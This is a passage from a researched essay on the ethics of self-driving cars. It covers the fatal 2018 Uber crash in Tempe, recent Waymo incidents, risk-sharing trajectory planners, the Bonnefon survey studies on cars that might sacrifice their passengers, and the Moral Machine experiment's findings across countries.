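Keeling also concedes that the critics are right to object when trolley cases are used to write instructions for the car. Rules such as Leben's need everyone's survival chances as an input, and a real car may not even be sure how many people are involved. He considers this objection decisive. He thinks philosophers should instead work out what matters in a crash and bring that to the engineers who design the software. Roff's position is fairly close, since she wants people to examine the objectives that engineers give their cars.

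### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, states that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

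According to the full NTSB report, the software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. The car was roughly 100 metres from the point of impact when its sensors first detected her. At 44 mph, a car needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set.

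The newsletter article *Blind Spot* describes a crash in which a self-driving car hit a woman with a bicycle. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object, but it dropped the plan when the lidar showed the bicycle moving into the car's path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid her within its braking limits.

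Uber's design then ruled out hard braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. If braking could only soften the impact, the car sounded an alert, slowed gradually and relied on the human operator. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

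Uber's engineers had therefore decided in advance what the car should do in an unavoidable collision, but they were weighing the trouble caused by false alarms against the safety of people in the road, not choosing between victims. The NTSB found that their design made testing more dangerous. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

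Nyholm recalls that the novelist Dorothy Allison, given a puzzle about a single lifeboat that could reach either five people or one, refused to choose and said the proper question was why there weren't more lifeboats. For the Tempe crash, it is likewise much more apt to ask why better precautions weren't in place than whom the car should have hit. The crash involved a 2018 prototype, so it is poor evidence of how well today's cars recognise people, but it shows how a self-driving car can kill someone without facing a dilemma.

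### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo now provides about 500,000 trips a week, according to Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026). The article is an opinion column in favour of robotaxis, but it cites insurance figures showing 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Those figures suggest that the cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they don't show whether any of the remaining crashes involved a dilemma.

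In Santa Monica, California, a pupil got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road in front of that car. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, leaving her with minor injuries. At that speed, even a car that reacted instantly would need about four metres to stop. Unless robotaxis pass every queue at walking pace, some collisions like this will happen, whatever Twohig's theory implies. However, the Waymo did not have to choose between victims, and braking was plainly the right response.

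Other serious crashes began with somebody else's driving. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, describes a crash in Los Angeles that July in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November, when an oncoming car struck a Waymo that had stopped at a junction and pushed it into another Waymo. Three people went to hospital, one of them with life-threatening injuries.

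Nothing in the accounts of these crashes, or of the one in Tempe, suggests a choice between victims. But these are only a few cases, and a short incident summary wouldn't show whether the software had rejected a path because it endangered someone else. The NTSB could reconstruct the car's plans in Tempe only because Uber handed over its data.

The number of miles driven so far is also too small to settle how rare fatal dilemmas are. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* calls it "frankly disingenuous" to pretend that they will be extremely rare or non-existent. Suppose that self-driving cars one day drive 10 trillion miles a year and meet one dilemma in every 10 billion miles (both figures are invented). They would meet 1,000 dilemmas a year, but at the same rate the chance of at least one in Waymo's 200 million miles would have been only about 2 per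 cent. If dilemmas occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of meeting none in *N* miles is $e^{-rN}$, which falls below 5 per cent only when *rN* exceeds about 3. So 200 million miles without a dilemma would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one in 67 million miles. A rate just under that limit would still produce nearly 150,000 dilemmas over 10 trillion miles.

A thousand cases a year would be enough to need a policy, but they would account for a small share of road deaths. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.35 million road deaths a year. Even if self-driving cars prevented 90 per cent of those, the most optimistic forecast they mention, 135,000 people would still die each year. If each of the 1,000 dilemmas killed one or two people, they would cause only about 1 per cent of those remaining deaths. An engineer who wants to save lives could therefore do more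 by working on other problems.

On 6 November 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, began to examine whether a software update covering 2,895 Waymo cars had stopped them from driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, though Waymo had reported no collisions. Land Line reports that in one case in Austin, the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

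### Small risks in every manoeuvre

A car that passes a stopped school bus saves its passenger some time but creates a small risk for any child who might be crossing. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that all driving involves trade-offs like this, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid them. People who debate dilemmas treat the collision as certain and discuss only its severity, while engineers concentrate on making collisions less likely. Krügel and Uhl think both groups overlook how every manoeuvre shifts risk from some road users to others.

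The Munich planner of Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp fits this view well, because it calculates everyone's risk on every trajectory, whether or not a crash is near. Suppose its car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with oncoming traffic. If the car squeezes past within its lane, it has a 12-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist. Multiplying that by a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 6 in a million. If the car moves out across the centre line, it gives the cyclist more room but risks a head-on collision. The table uses invented figures to show each person's risk in millionths.

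| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Pass wide | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

This comparison of the two ways of overtaking assumes that the worst possible harm is 0.5 in both and that nobody is at fault. The average risk is 2 for passing close and 2.67 for passing wide, so a planner that minimised total risk would pass close. But passing close puts all the risk on the cyclist. Inequality, measured as the average difference in risk between each pair of people, is 4 for passing close and only 0.67 for passing wide. A planner that also weighs inequality therefore passes wide once the weight on inequality, $w_E$, is more than a fifth of the weight on average risk, $w_B$. At the crossing with failed brakes, the weight on inequality made no difference because inequality was the same in both options.

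The worst-harm term is harder to use in ordinary traffic. It ignores probability, so its value of 0.5 is more than 100,000 times larger than the other terms here. Unless designers give it a tiny weight, a slight difference in the worst possible injury would decide almost every manoeuvre.

The weights may matter mostly outside emergencies, because in the Munich simulations the benefit of equal weights was hard to see once an accident happened.

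Waiting behind the cyclist is the safest option, but it delays the passenger. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* presents a five-step model that uses the same definition of risk and ranks comfort and mobility below safety. If a planner applied that ranking without exception, the car would never overtake, and might never drive at all. Designers therefore have to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable for a faster journey.

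Evans and colleagues handle the trade-off differently in their *Ethical Valence Theory*, an account of competing claims. They hold that in normal driving the car has reason to put its passenger's safety first, and that the claims of pedestrians and cyclists compete with the passenger's when a collision becomes unavoidable. In the example, a car that put its passenger first would pass close to the cyclist, because the cyclist would then bear all the risk. The Munich planner could avoid this with a large enough weight on inequality. If most of the risk on real roads comes from ordinary manoeuvres, a theory that favours the passenger until an emergency begins leaves much of the unfairness in place. However, the theory is explicitly a "what if" study. Designers can use it to try out different *moral profiles*, or settings for whose claims count most, and Evans and colleagues do not recommend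 any particular one.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a similar overtaking problem to 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. A passenger has an important meeting in 20 minutes and will arrive on time only if the car keeps its speed. A cyclist ahead is going half as fast, so the trip would take 40 minutes if the car stayed behind all the way. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking and the car detects no safe passing zone, although the opposite lane is empty for now.

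The researchers used the interviews to identify 13 categories of reasons that a car should take into account. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about traffic law. Their views on efficiency, comfort and public acceptance depended on the situation. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may sometimes break a traffic rule when following it strictly would undermine something more important, provided the exception is well justified.

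The researchers found their experts through professional networks and referrals, and about half of the 35 people they approached did not take part. The sample cannot show what the public or most experts think. The study also ranks priorities but does not weight them, so an engineer would still not know how many minutes of delay would justify crossing the line.

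## Would people accept a car that might sacrifice its passengers?

A car programmed to minimise deaths can only save lives if people are willing to ride in it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys on whether Americans would ride in such a car. The results were published in *Science* in 2016. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated copy of the published paper, gives the total number of participants as 1,928. They came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each received 25 cents. Such participants do not necessarily represent the American population.

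### What the six surveys found

In Study 1, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Seventy-six per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Participants also rated how such cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. They were less confident that manufacturers would do this, with a median of 70.

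Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval was strong once the sacrifice saved at least five.

In Study 3, 259 people imagined themselves in the car alone, with a colleague or with a family member. They rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when they imagined a relative in the car, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 66). When participants then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 for one that would kill them and their relative to minimise deaths, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

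Much of that gap depends on who else is in the car. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, give average ratings from Study 3, some of them read off a graph. With a relative aboard, the protective car scored 46 and the car that minimised deaths scored 27. With a colleague aboard, they scored 41 and about 37. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and that most cars carry only one person.

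In Study 4, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each one was, then by how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and finally by how likely they would be to buy it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. An algorithm that killed one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three, so participants were willing to buy a car that sacrificed one person for ten when that person was not the passenger.

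The last two surveys asked about the law. In Study 5 (376 people), either a human driver or an algorithm could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. Participants rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support never reached the midpoint of the scale. For an algorithm that saved ten pedestrians, the confidence interval for average support was 33 to 46.

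The 393 participants in Study 6 were asked whether the government should require cars to minimise deaths. Support was again below the midpoint, even among participants who imagined that they alone would die to save ten pedestrians. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

### Why this is a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call the result a *social dilemma*, a broader term for conflicts like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two villages, East and West, each have one car. One day, each car will be in the other village, carrying one person from its own, and will have to kill either that passenger or ten local residents on the road. The table shows how many people each village loses.

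| | West's car minimises deaths | West's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| **East's car minimises deaths** | East 1, West 1 | East 11, West 0 |
| **East's car protects its passenger** | East 0, West 11 | East 10, West 10 |

Whatever West does, East loses one person fewer by choosing the protective car. The same is true for West, so both choose it and each loses ten people instead of one. East does best when it has a protective car and West has one that minimises deaths, which is roughly what the participants in Study 4 wanted. The temptation is stronger for a single buyer in a large country, because her choice of car has almost no effect on the cars she meets as a pedestrian. Rahwan told MIT News that if everybody chose this way, the result would be a "tragedy" in which the cars did not minimise casualties.

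A law could force both villages into the top left cell, which is why some philosophers favour a mandatory setting. Bonnefon and colleagues think regulation may be necessary, but warn that it could cause more deaths than it prevents. If people refuse to buy regulated cars, they will keep driving themselves and have accidents that self-driving cars would have avoided.

A rough calculation with the earlier figures shows how easily this could happen. Preventing 90 per cent of road deaths worldwide would save about 3,300 lives a day. Suppose self-driving cars faced 1,000 fatal dilemmas a year, and that minimising deaths saved nine lives in each. A mandate would then save 9,000 lives a year, and delaying the cars by three days would cancel out a year of that benefit. A one-year delay would take 135 years to make up.

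The calculation makes generous assumptions about the cars, and it doesn't show whether a mandate would delay them. The warning about delay rests on the fall in ratings from 59 to 21 in Study 6, which doesn't imply that sales would fall by nearly two thirds. Participants also gave these ratings after considering a scenario in which the car might kill them, which most people don't do when shopping for a car. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap reflects public feeling about a very new issue and may not last.

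### Imagining yourself on the road

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that some scenarios showed only the passenger's side. Participants may not have realised that car buyers are sometimes pedestrians too. Martin and colleagues suggest that people who imagined both roles might no longer want one kind of car for themselves and another for everyone else.

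This might make people more generous, but it would not remove the dilemma. The villagers in the table know that they will be in both positions, and each village still does better with a protective car. Martin and colleagues also propose asking how willing participants would be to have other people buy each kind of car. Study 4 had already asked a very similar question, and the answers made the conflict more obvious.

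Later research varied the participant's position. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark. In the simplest, 807 Americans imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and chose whether the car should kill one passenger or one pedestrian. The share who sacrificed the pedestrian was 32.4 per cent among imagined passengers, 30.7 per cent among observers and 22.8 per cent among imagined pedestrians. People favoured themselves, but about two thirds of the imagined passengers still chose to sacrifice themselves.

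Time pressure made a bigger difference than position. Participants with five seconds to answer chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for those with thirty seconds. However, Frank and colleagues excluded a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly in the five-second group or too quickly in the thirty-second group, and these exclusions may explain some of the difference.

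These results are hard to reconcile with Study 2 of the original surveys, in which only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. The participant's position can't explain the difference, since even those who imagined being the passenger mostly spared the pedestrian. The car's initial direction doesn't seem to matter either. When Frank and colleagues repeated their study with the car heading for a barrier instead of the pedestrian, the answers barely changed. The much larger Moral Machine experiment found only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. People's preferences when one life is at stake on each side may therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask.

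People agree more when the numbers are unequal. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports five experiments in Germany. In the first two, 325 people recruited mainly around a university and 365 from an online panel chose between saving one passenger and saving one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Participants who imagined themselves as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as the passenger were the least willing, but willingness rose with the number of pedestrians in every group. Most participants who imagined themselves as the passenger accepted their own death to save a larger group.

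The next two experiments, with 312 and 388 people, put one pedestrian on the road and up to ten passengers in the car. Most people who imagined being the pedestrian likewise accepted that the car should kill them to save several passengers. Approval of saving the larger number therefore held whether people imagined being in the car or on the road, although they still favoured their own side.

Perhaps these people only wanted to look unselfish. To test this, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. One group answered directly, and 41.0 per cent wanted the car to save them. The others saw two statements together, one saying that the car should save them and the other concerning their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one.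 Nobody could work out an individual's opinion from this, but the researchers could estimate the share of selfish answers in the group. If that share is $\pi$ and the probability of a birthday in those two months is $p$, the share who answer "both or neither" is

$$\pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)$$

According to official statistics, $p$ is 0.158. If 57 per cent answered "both or neither", for example, $\pi$ would be about 0.40. The actual estimate was 40.1 per cent, almost the same as in the group that answered directly. There was no sign in the experiment that people were hiding selfish opinions about what the car should do, but participants weren't asked whether they would buy such a car.

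Mayer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Huang and others that gives Martin's suggestion some support. Participants who had first considered a dilemma from behind a veil of ignorance were more willing than other participants to save the greater number in the next dilemma.

### How many passengers for one pedestrian?

A representative Swedish survey from 2024, *Should it stay, or swerve?* by Habla, Kataria and colleagues, measured the trade-off more finely. It collected 12,815 decisions from 1,317 people. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of the car, which can either hit the rock and kill its passengers or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing in the other lane. Each group has between one and five people.

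When everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault, 78 per cent of choices sacrificed the passengers. Most choices also saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, but only 20 per cent of participants did so every time. Habla and colleagues used a statistical model to find out why, and found that the average participant would let the car kill a lone pedestrian only if this saved about four passengers. Beyond that threshold, each extra pedestrian counted about as much as each extra passenger. The average participant would therefore have the car swerve away from the rock to save four passengers if this killed one pedestrian, but not if it killed two.

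With three passengers and one pedestrian, the average Swede would have the car kill the passengers to save the pedestrian, which is far from simply minimising deaths. A survey that only compared one life with ten would not reveal this preference, because ten is well past the threshold for saving the larger group.

The threshold fell to about two passengers when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to about six when they were children. Frank and colleagues found the opposite effect for jaywalking in a study of 608 people, who were slightly less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed lawfully. That result only just reached statistical significance, and the Swedish study had a larger and more representative sample.

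### What buyers and riders care about

The gap between moral approval and willingness to buy has also appeared outside the United States. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, found that Japanese consumers tended not to want the cars they considered moral, and that trust in self-driving cars was a critical factor. Liu, in *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles*, surveyed 580 people, who judged selfish and utilitarian cars equally right but were more inclined to use the selfish ones.

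The reaction to a mandate has been less consistent across countries. Morita's doctoral thesis, *Consumers' Evaluation of Japan's Resource Policies* (2020), reports that regulation did not affect what Japanese consumers would buy. If that is right, the warning about delayed adoption may not apply in Japan. Japanese consumers were in any case unwilling to pay enough for highly automated cars to make them commercially viable, which was a more basic obstacle to adoption than ethics.

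A recent Korean study suggests that the car's moral rule may matter less to buyers than the American surveys implied. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 1,032 people choose between hypothetical cars that differed in five ways: whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was liable for accidents, the annual risk of an accident, whether the algorithm could be personalised, and the price. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices, while a lower risk of accidents made a car much more attractive, as did making the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the driver.

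Opposing preferences can cancel out to give an average effect near zero, and Kim and colleagues found that men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver. But their method resembles real shopping more than the 2015 surveys did, because the moral rule was only one of five features.

Language models are a poor substitute for asking buyers. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the questions from Study 3 in 200 separate sessions. When the imagined car carried a family member, the model's average likelihood of buying was 66 for the car that minimised deaths and 14 for the car that protected its passengers, whereas people preferred the protective car.

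Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, which may change what they accept. According to Wiener Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz auf der Straße*, Bonnefon suggested in 2016 that people see their car as a personal possession, so the idea that it might kill them feels like a betrayal. If cars became as interchangeable as trams or underground carriages, people might choose whichever made everyone safest.

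In one of Frank and colleagues' experiments, however, people who imagined being the passenger were less willing to be sacrificed if they sat in the back. The experiment showed 302 people a driverless car with its passenger in either the front or the back seat. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 18.4 per cent chose to sacrifice the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front, compared with 44.9 per cent when the passenger sat in the back. The researchers think that people treat someone in the "driver's" seat as partly responsible, even when the car drives itself. Robotaxi passengers usually sit in the back, so they may be less willing to be sacrificed than surveys about privately owned cars suggest, though each group in the experiment had only about 50 people.

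## What did the Moral Machine experiment find?

Researchers launched the Moral Machine, an online game, in June 2016. It asked millions of people about nine features of a crash at once, whereas the surveys of would-be passengers and buyers each asked at most a couple of thousand people about a few. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses the 39.61 million decisions that players from 233 countries and territories had made by late December 2017.

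### How the game worked

In each dilemma, the player saw two pictures of what a self-driving car could do after its brakes suddenly failed. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. The player clicked on the outcome they preferred, and the next dilemma appeared. A session had 13 dilemmas, but players could stop early or start another session. The site was in ten languages by 2017, though it presented the dilemmas mainly through pictures and showed a written description only if the player asked for it.

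Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Six of the nine features described the groups: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Every session had two dilemmas about each of these, plus one with completely random groups. The software varied the other three features at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

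The six features give about 26 million possible dilemmas in total, not counting the completely random ones. A gender dilemma, for example, sets one to five female characters against their male counterparts. There are seven female characters, so choosing one to five, with repeats allowed, gives 7 + 28 + 84 + 210 + 462 = 791 match-ups. By the researchers' count, the three extra features multiply that by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, which makes 14,238 gender dilemmas.

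A conventional survey could not cover so many dilemmas, and even the Moral Machine left most of them out. Players made about 6 million decisions about the number of characters, but that feature has 21 million possible dilemmas. The researchers therefore had to pool answers to different dilemmas. They also needed more players because they wanted separate results for each country.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

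To pool the answers, Awad and colleagues calculated an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) for each feature. This is the change in the probability that players spare a group when one of its features changes, averaged over all the other features. For age, it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_t p(t)\,\big[P(\text{spare}\mid\text{young},t)-P(\text{spare}\mid\text{old},t)\big]$$

where $t$ is a combination of the other features and $p(t)$ is the weight that combination gets in the average.

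The worldwide AMCE for age was 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and the player had to spare exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Players therefore spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent.

A designer who knew only the average preference for sparing the young would not know how much it depended on whether they were crossing legally. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) breaks down some of the same data by crossing signal. In one set of age dilemmas with female characters, players spared the young 94 per cent of the time when the young were crossing legally, 93 per cent when there was no signal, and 72 per cent when they were crossing illegally. Subtracting the share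 who spared the old gives effects of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.44, which average 0.73.

The game showed dilemmas without a signal more often than the others, so Awad and colleagues gave less weight to answers from the conditions that came up more often. Pooling all the answers in this set without this weighting would give 0.78 instead of 0.73.

An AMCE also doesn't show how much people disagree. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every player spared the young in about three quarters of dilemmas, with the other features determining which ones. It could also mean that half the players always spared the young, while the other half ignored age and so spared them about half the time.

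### The nine preferences in order

Awad and colleagues give exact worldwide figures for only two of the nine effects, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course, and show the others as bars on a graph. The table ranks all nine by worldwide strength. Its ranges are approximate because they come from the axes of a graph that plots the effects for 130 countries. The last column converts each range into the share of choices that matched the preference.

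| Rank | Preference | Effect across countries | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| 2 | More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| 3 | Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| 4 | Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| 5 | Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| 6 | Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
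| 7 | Females over males | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| 8 | Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| 9 | Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

Players' choices depended least on whether the car had to swerve and whether the victims were its passengers, two structural features that philosophers have argued about at length. Worldwide, players kept the car on course only about 53 per cent of the time. They cared much more about how many characters would die, so a strict rule against redirecting harm would often have gone against their choices.

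The weak preference for sparing pedestrians is surprising given the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, in which most choices sacrificed the passengers. In that survey, the car always had to swerve to kill the pedestrians, so a dislike of swerving may have contributed to those choices. But if Swedes dislike swerving as little as the Moral Machine's players did, this would explain only a small part of the difference between the two results.

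For the main analysis, Awad and colleagues measured the fifth preference, on social status, only by comparing homeless people with executives. The result therefore can't show whether players would favour, say, a teacher over a cleaner.

The completely random dilemmas let researchers compare individual characters. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were most likely to spare the baby, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked second from last, below the dog.

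### Who played

About 2.3 million visitors chose to take part. Some 490,000 also completed a survey about themselves. Most of these were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not represent any country's population, and that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They add that the sample probably resembles the first people who will use self-driving cars. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to predict who will buy a self-driving car, but the cars will also endanger people who never buy one.

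As a check, the researchers reweighted the answers of American players to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring about the stronger preferences, but the reweighting assumes that players think like non-players with the same demographics. The researchers did this check only for the United States.

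Preferences differed little between groups of players. Awad and colleagues compared players by age, gender, income, education, political views and religiosity, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women spared females more often than males, though this preference was stronger among women.

In a combined analysis of all six characteristics, being male reduced the inclination to spare females by 0.06. A rise of one standard deviation (a common unit for how much people differ) in religiosity increased the inclination to spare humans over pets by 0.09. The published paper gives both figures as percentages, but they look like regression coefficients, which would mean 6 and 9 percentage points. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kinds of groups and found the largest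 gaps between older and younger players and between men and women. Political views made little difference.

Groups can agree even when the people in them often disagree. If men and women both showed an effect of 0.1 for some feature, both groups would have the same preference overall, yet 45 per cent of all choices would go against it.

The game also simplified the crash by telling players for certain who each character was and who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty was technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The results therefore can't show how players would weigh a 90 per cent risk to one person against a 40 per cent risk to three. Players also had no option to treat both groups equally, and *Life and death decisions* objects that the findings on age, gender, fitness and status contradict well-documented preferences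 for equal treatment.

In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, published in Behavioral Scientist, one of the game's creators warns against treating the preferences as instructions for programmers or regulators. He writes that the public can be ill-informed and biased, and he finds the preference for people of higher status troubling. Other researchers have nevertheless used the data to build a decision rule.

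### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. A country's nine AMCEs form its *preference vector*, which lists the weight its players put on each feature. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared the worldwide vector with the vectors of 75 language model configurations and found that larger models tended to be closer to it.

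To group the countries, the researchers first rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries. Without this step, the weak preference for staying on course would have had almost no influence on the grouping. They then started with each country in its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups, measured by the distance between their vectors, until only one remained. Stopping two merges earlier gives three clusters.

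The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some current or former French territories.

The clusters differ mainly in the strength of each preference. Players in Eastern countries had much weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status than players elsewhere, while players in Southern countries had much stronger ones. Southern players also cared more about sparing women and the fit, and less about sparing humans over pets. Western players were more inclined to leave the car on course. They also had the strongest preference for saving the larger group, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. Preferences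 for sparing pedestrians and people who crossed legally were similar across all three clusters.

The cluster names are only loose descriptions. When the researchers divided the countries into nine groups instead of three, Brazil joined Poland and Russia, Sri Lanka and Singapore joined Switzerland and the Nordic countries, and France joined Morocco, Algeria and Hungary. Individual countries can also differ from the rest of their cluster. Prospect reports that France, although in the Southern cluster, ranked fourth out of 117 countries for saving the most lives, while Japan came last.

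To test whether the nine groups reflected cultural differences, Awad and colleagues compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard classification of countries by their values. If each group is labelled with its most common region, the label is right for about 59 per cent of countries, far more than with 1,000 random groupings. The researchers also checked whether language had produced the clusters by leaving out every answer for which the player had opened the written description. The same three clusters appeared, with small changes among the countries linked to France.

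The positions of the smallest countries are much less certain. One country had 101 players. If each played a single session, together they answered 202 age dilemmas, and the margin of error on that country's age effect would be about 0.12 either way. Most countries' age effects lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, so chance alone could move a country that small from one end of the range to the other. The largest country had 448,125 players, so chance has little effect on its position.

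### What goes with a country's preferences

Awad and colleagues then looked for characteristics of countries that are related to the preferences of players there. They used a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the countries are in the same order on two measures, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Countries with more... | have a stronger preference for sparing... | Correlation | Number of countries |
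|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | The young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Lawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Lawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Equality in health and survival for women | Females | 0.29 | 104 |

*Individualism* here means a culture's emphasis on the individual over the group. Researchers measured it with a questionnaire given largely to IBM employees. Awad and colleagues suggest that individualistic cultures stress the value of each life, and so care more about how many people are saved, while collectivist cultures stress respect for older people. The health measure combines women's life expectancy relative to men's with the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which is lower where parents abort or kill girls. In countries where women do better on this measure,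 players were more willing to sacrifice men.

These relationships are real but modest. With a correlation of 0.3, countries' ranks on the rule of law account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in their ranks on sparing lawful pedestrians. The researchers report that a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

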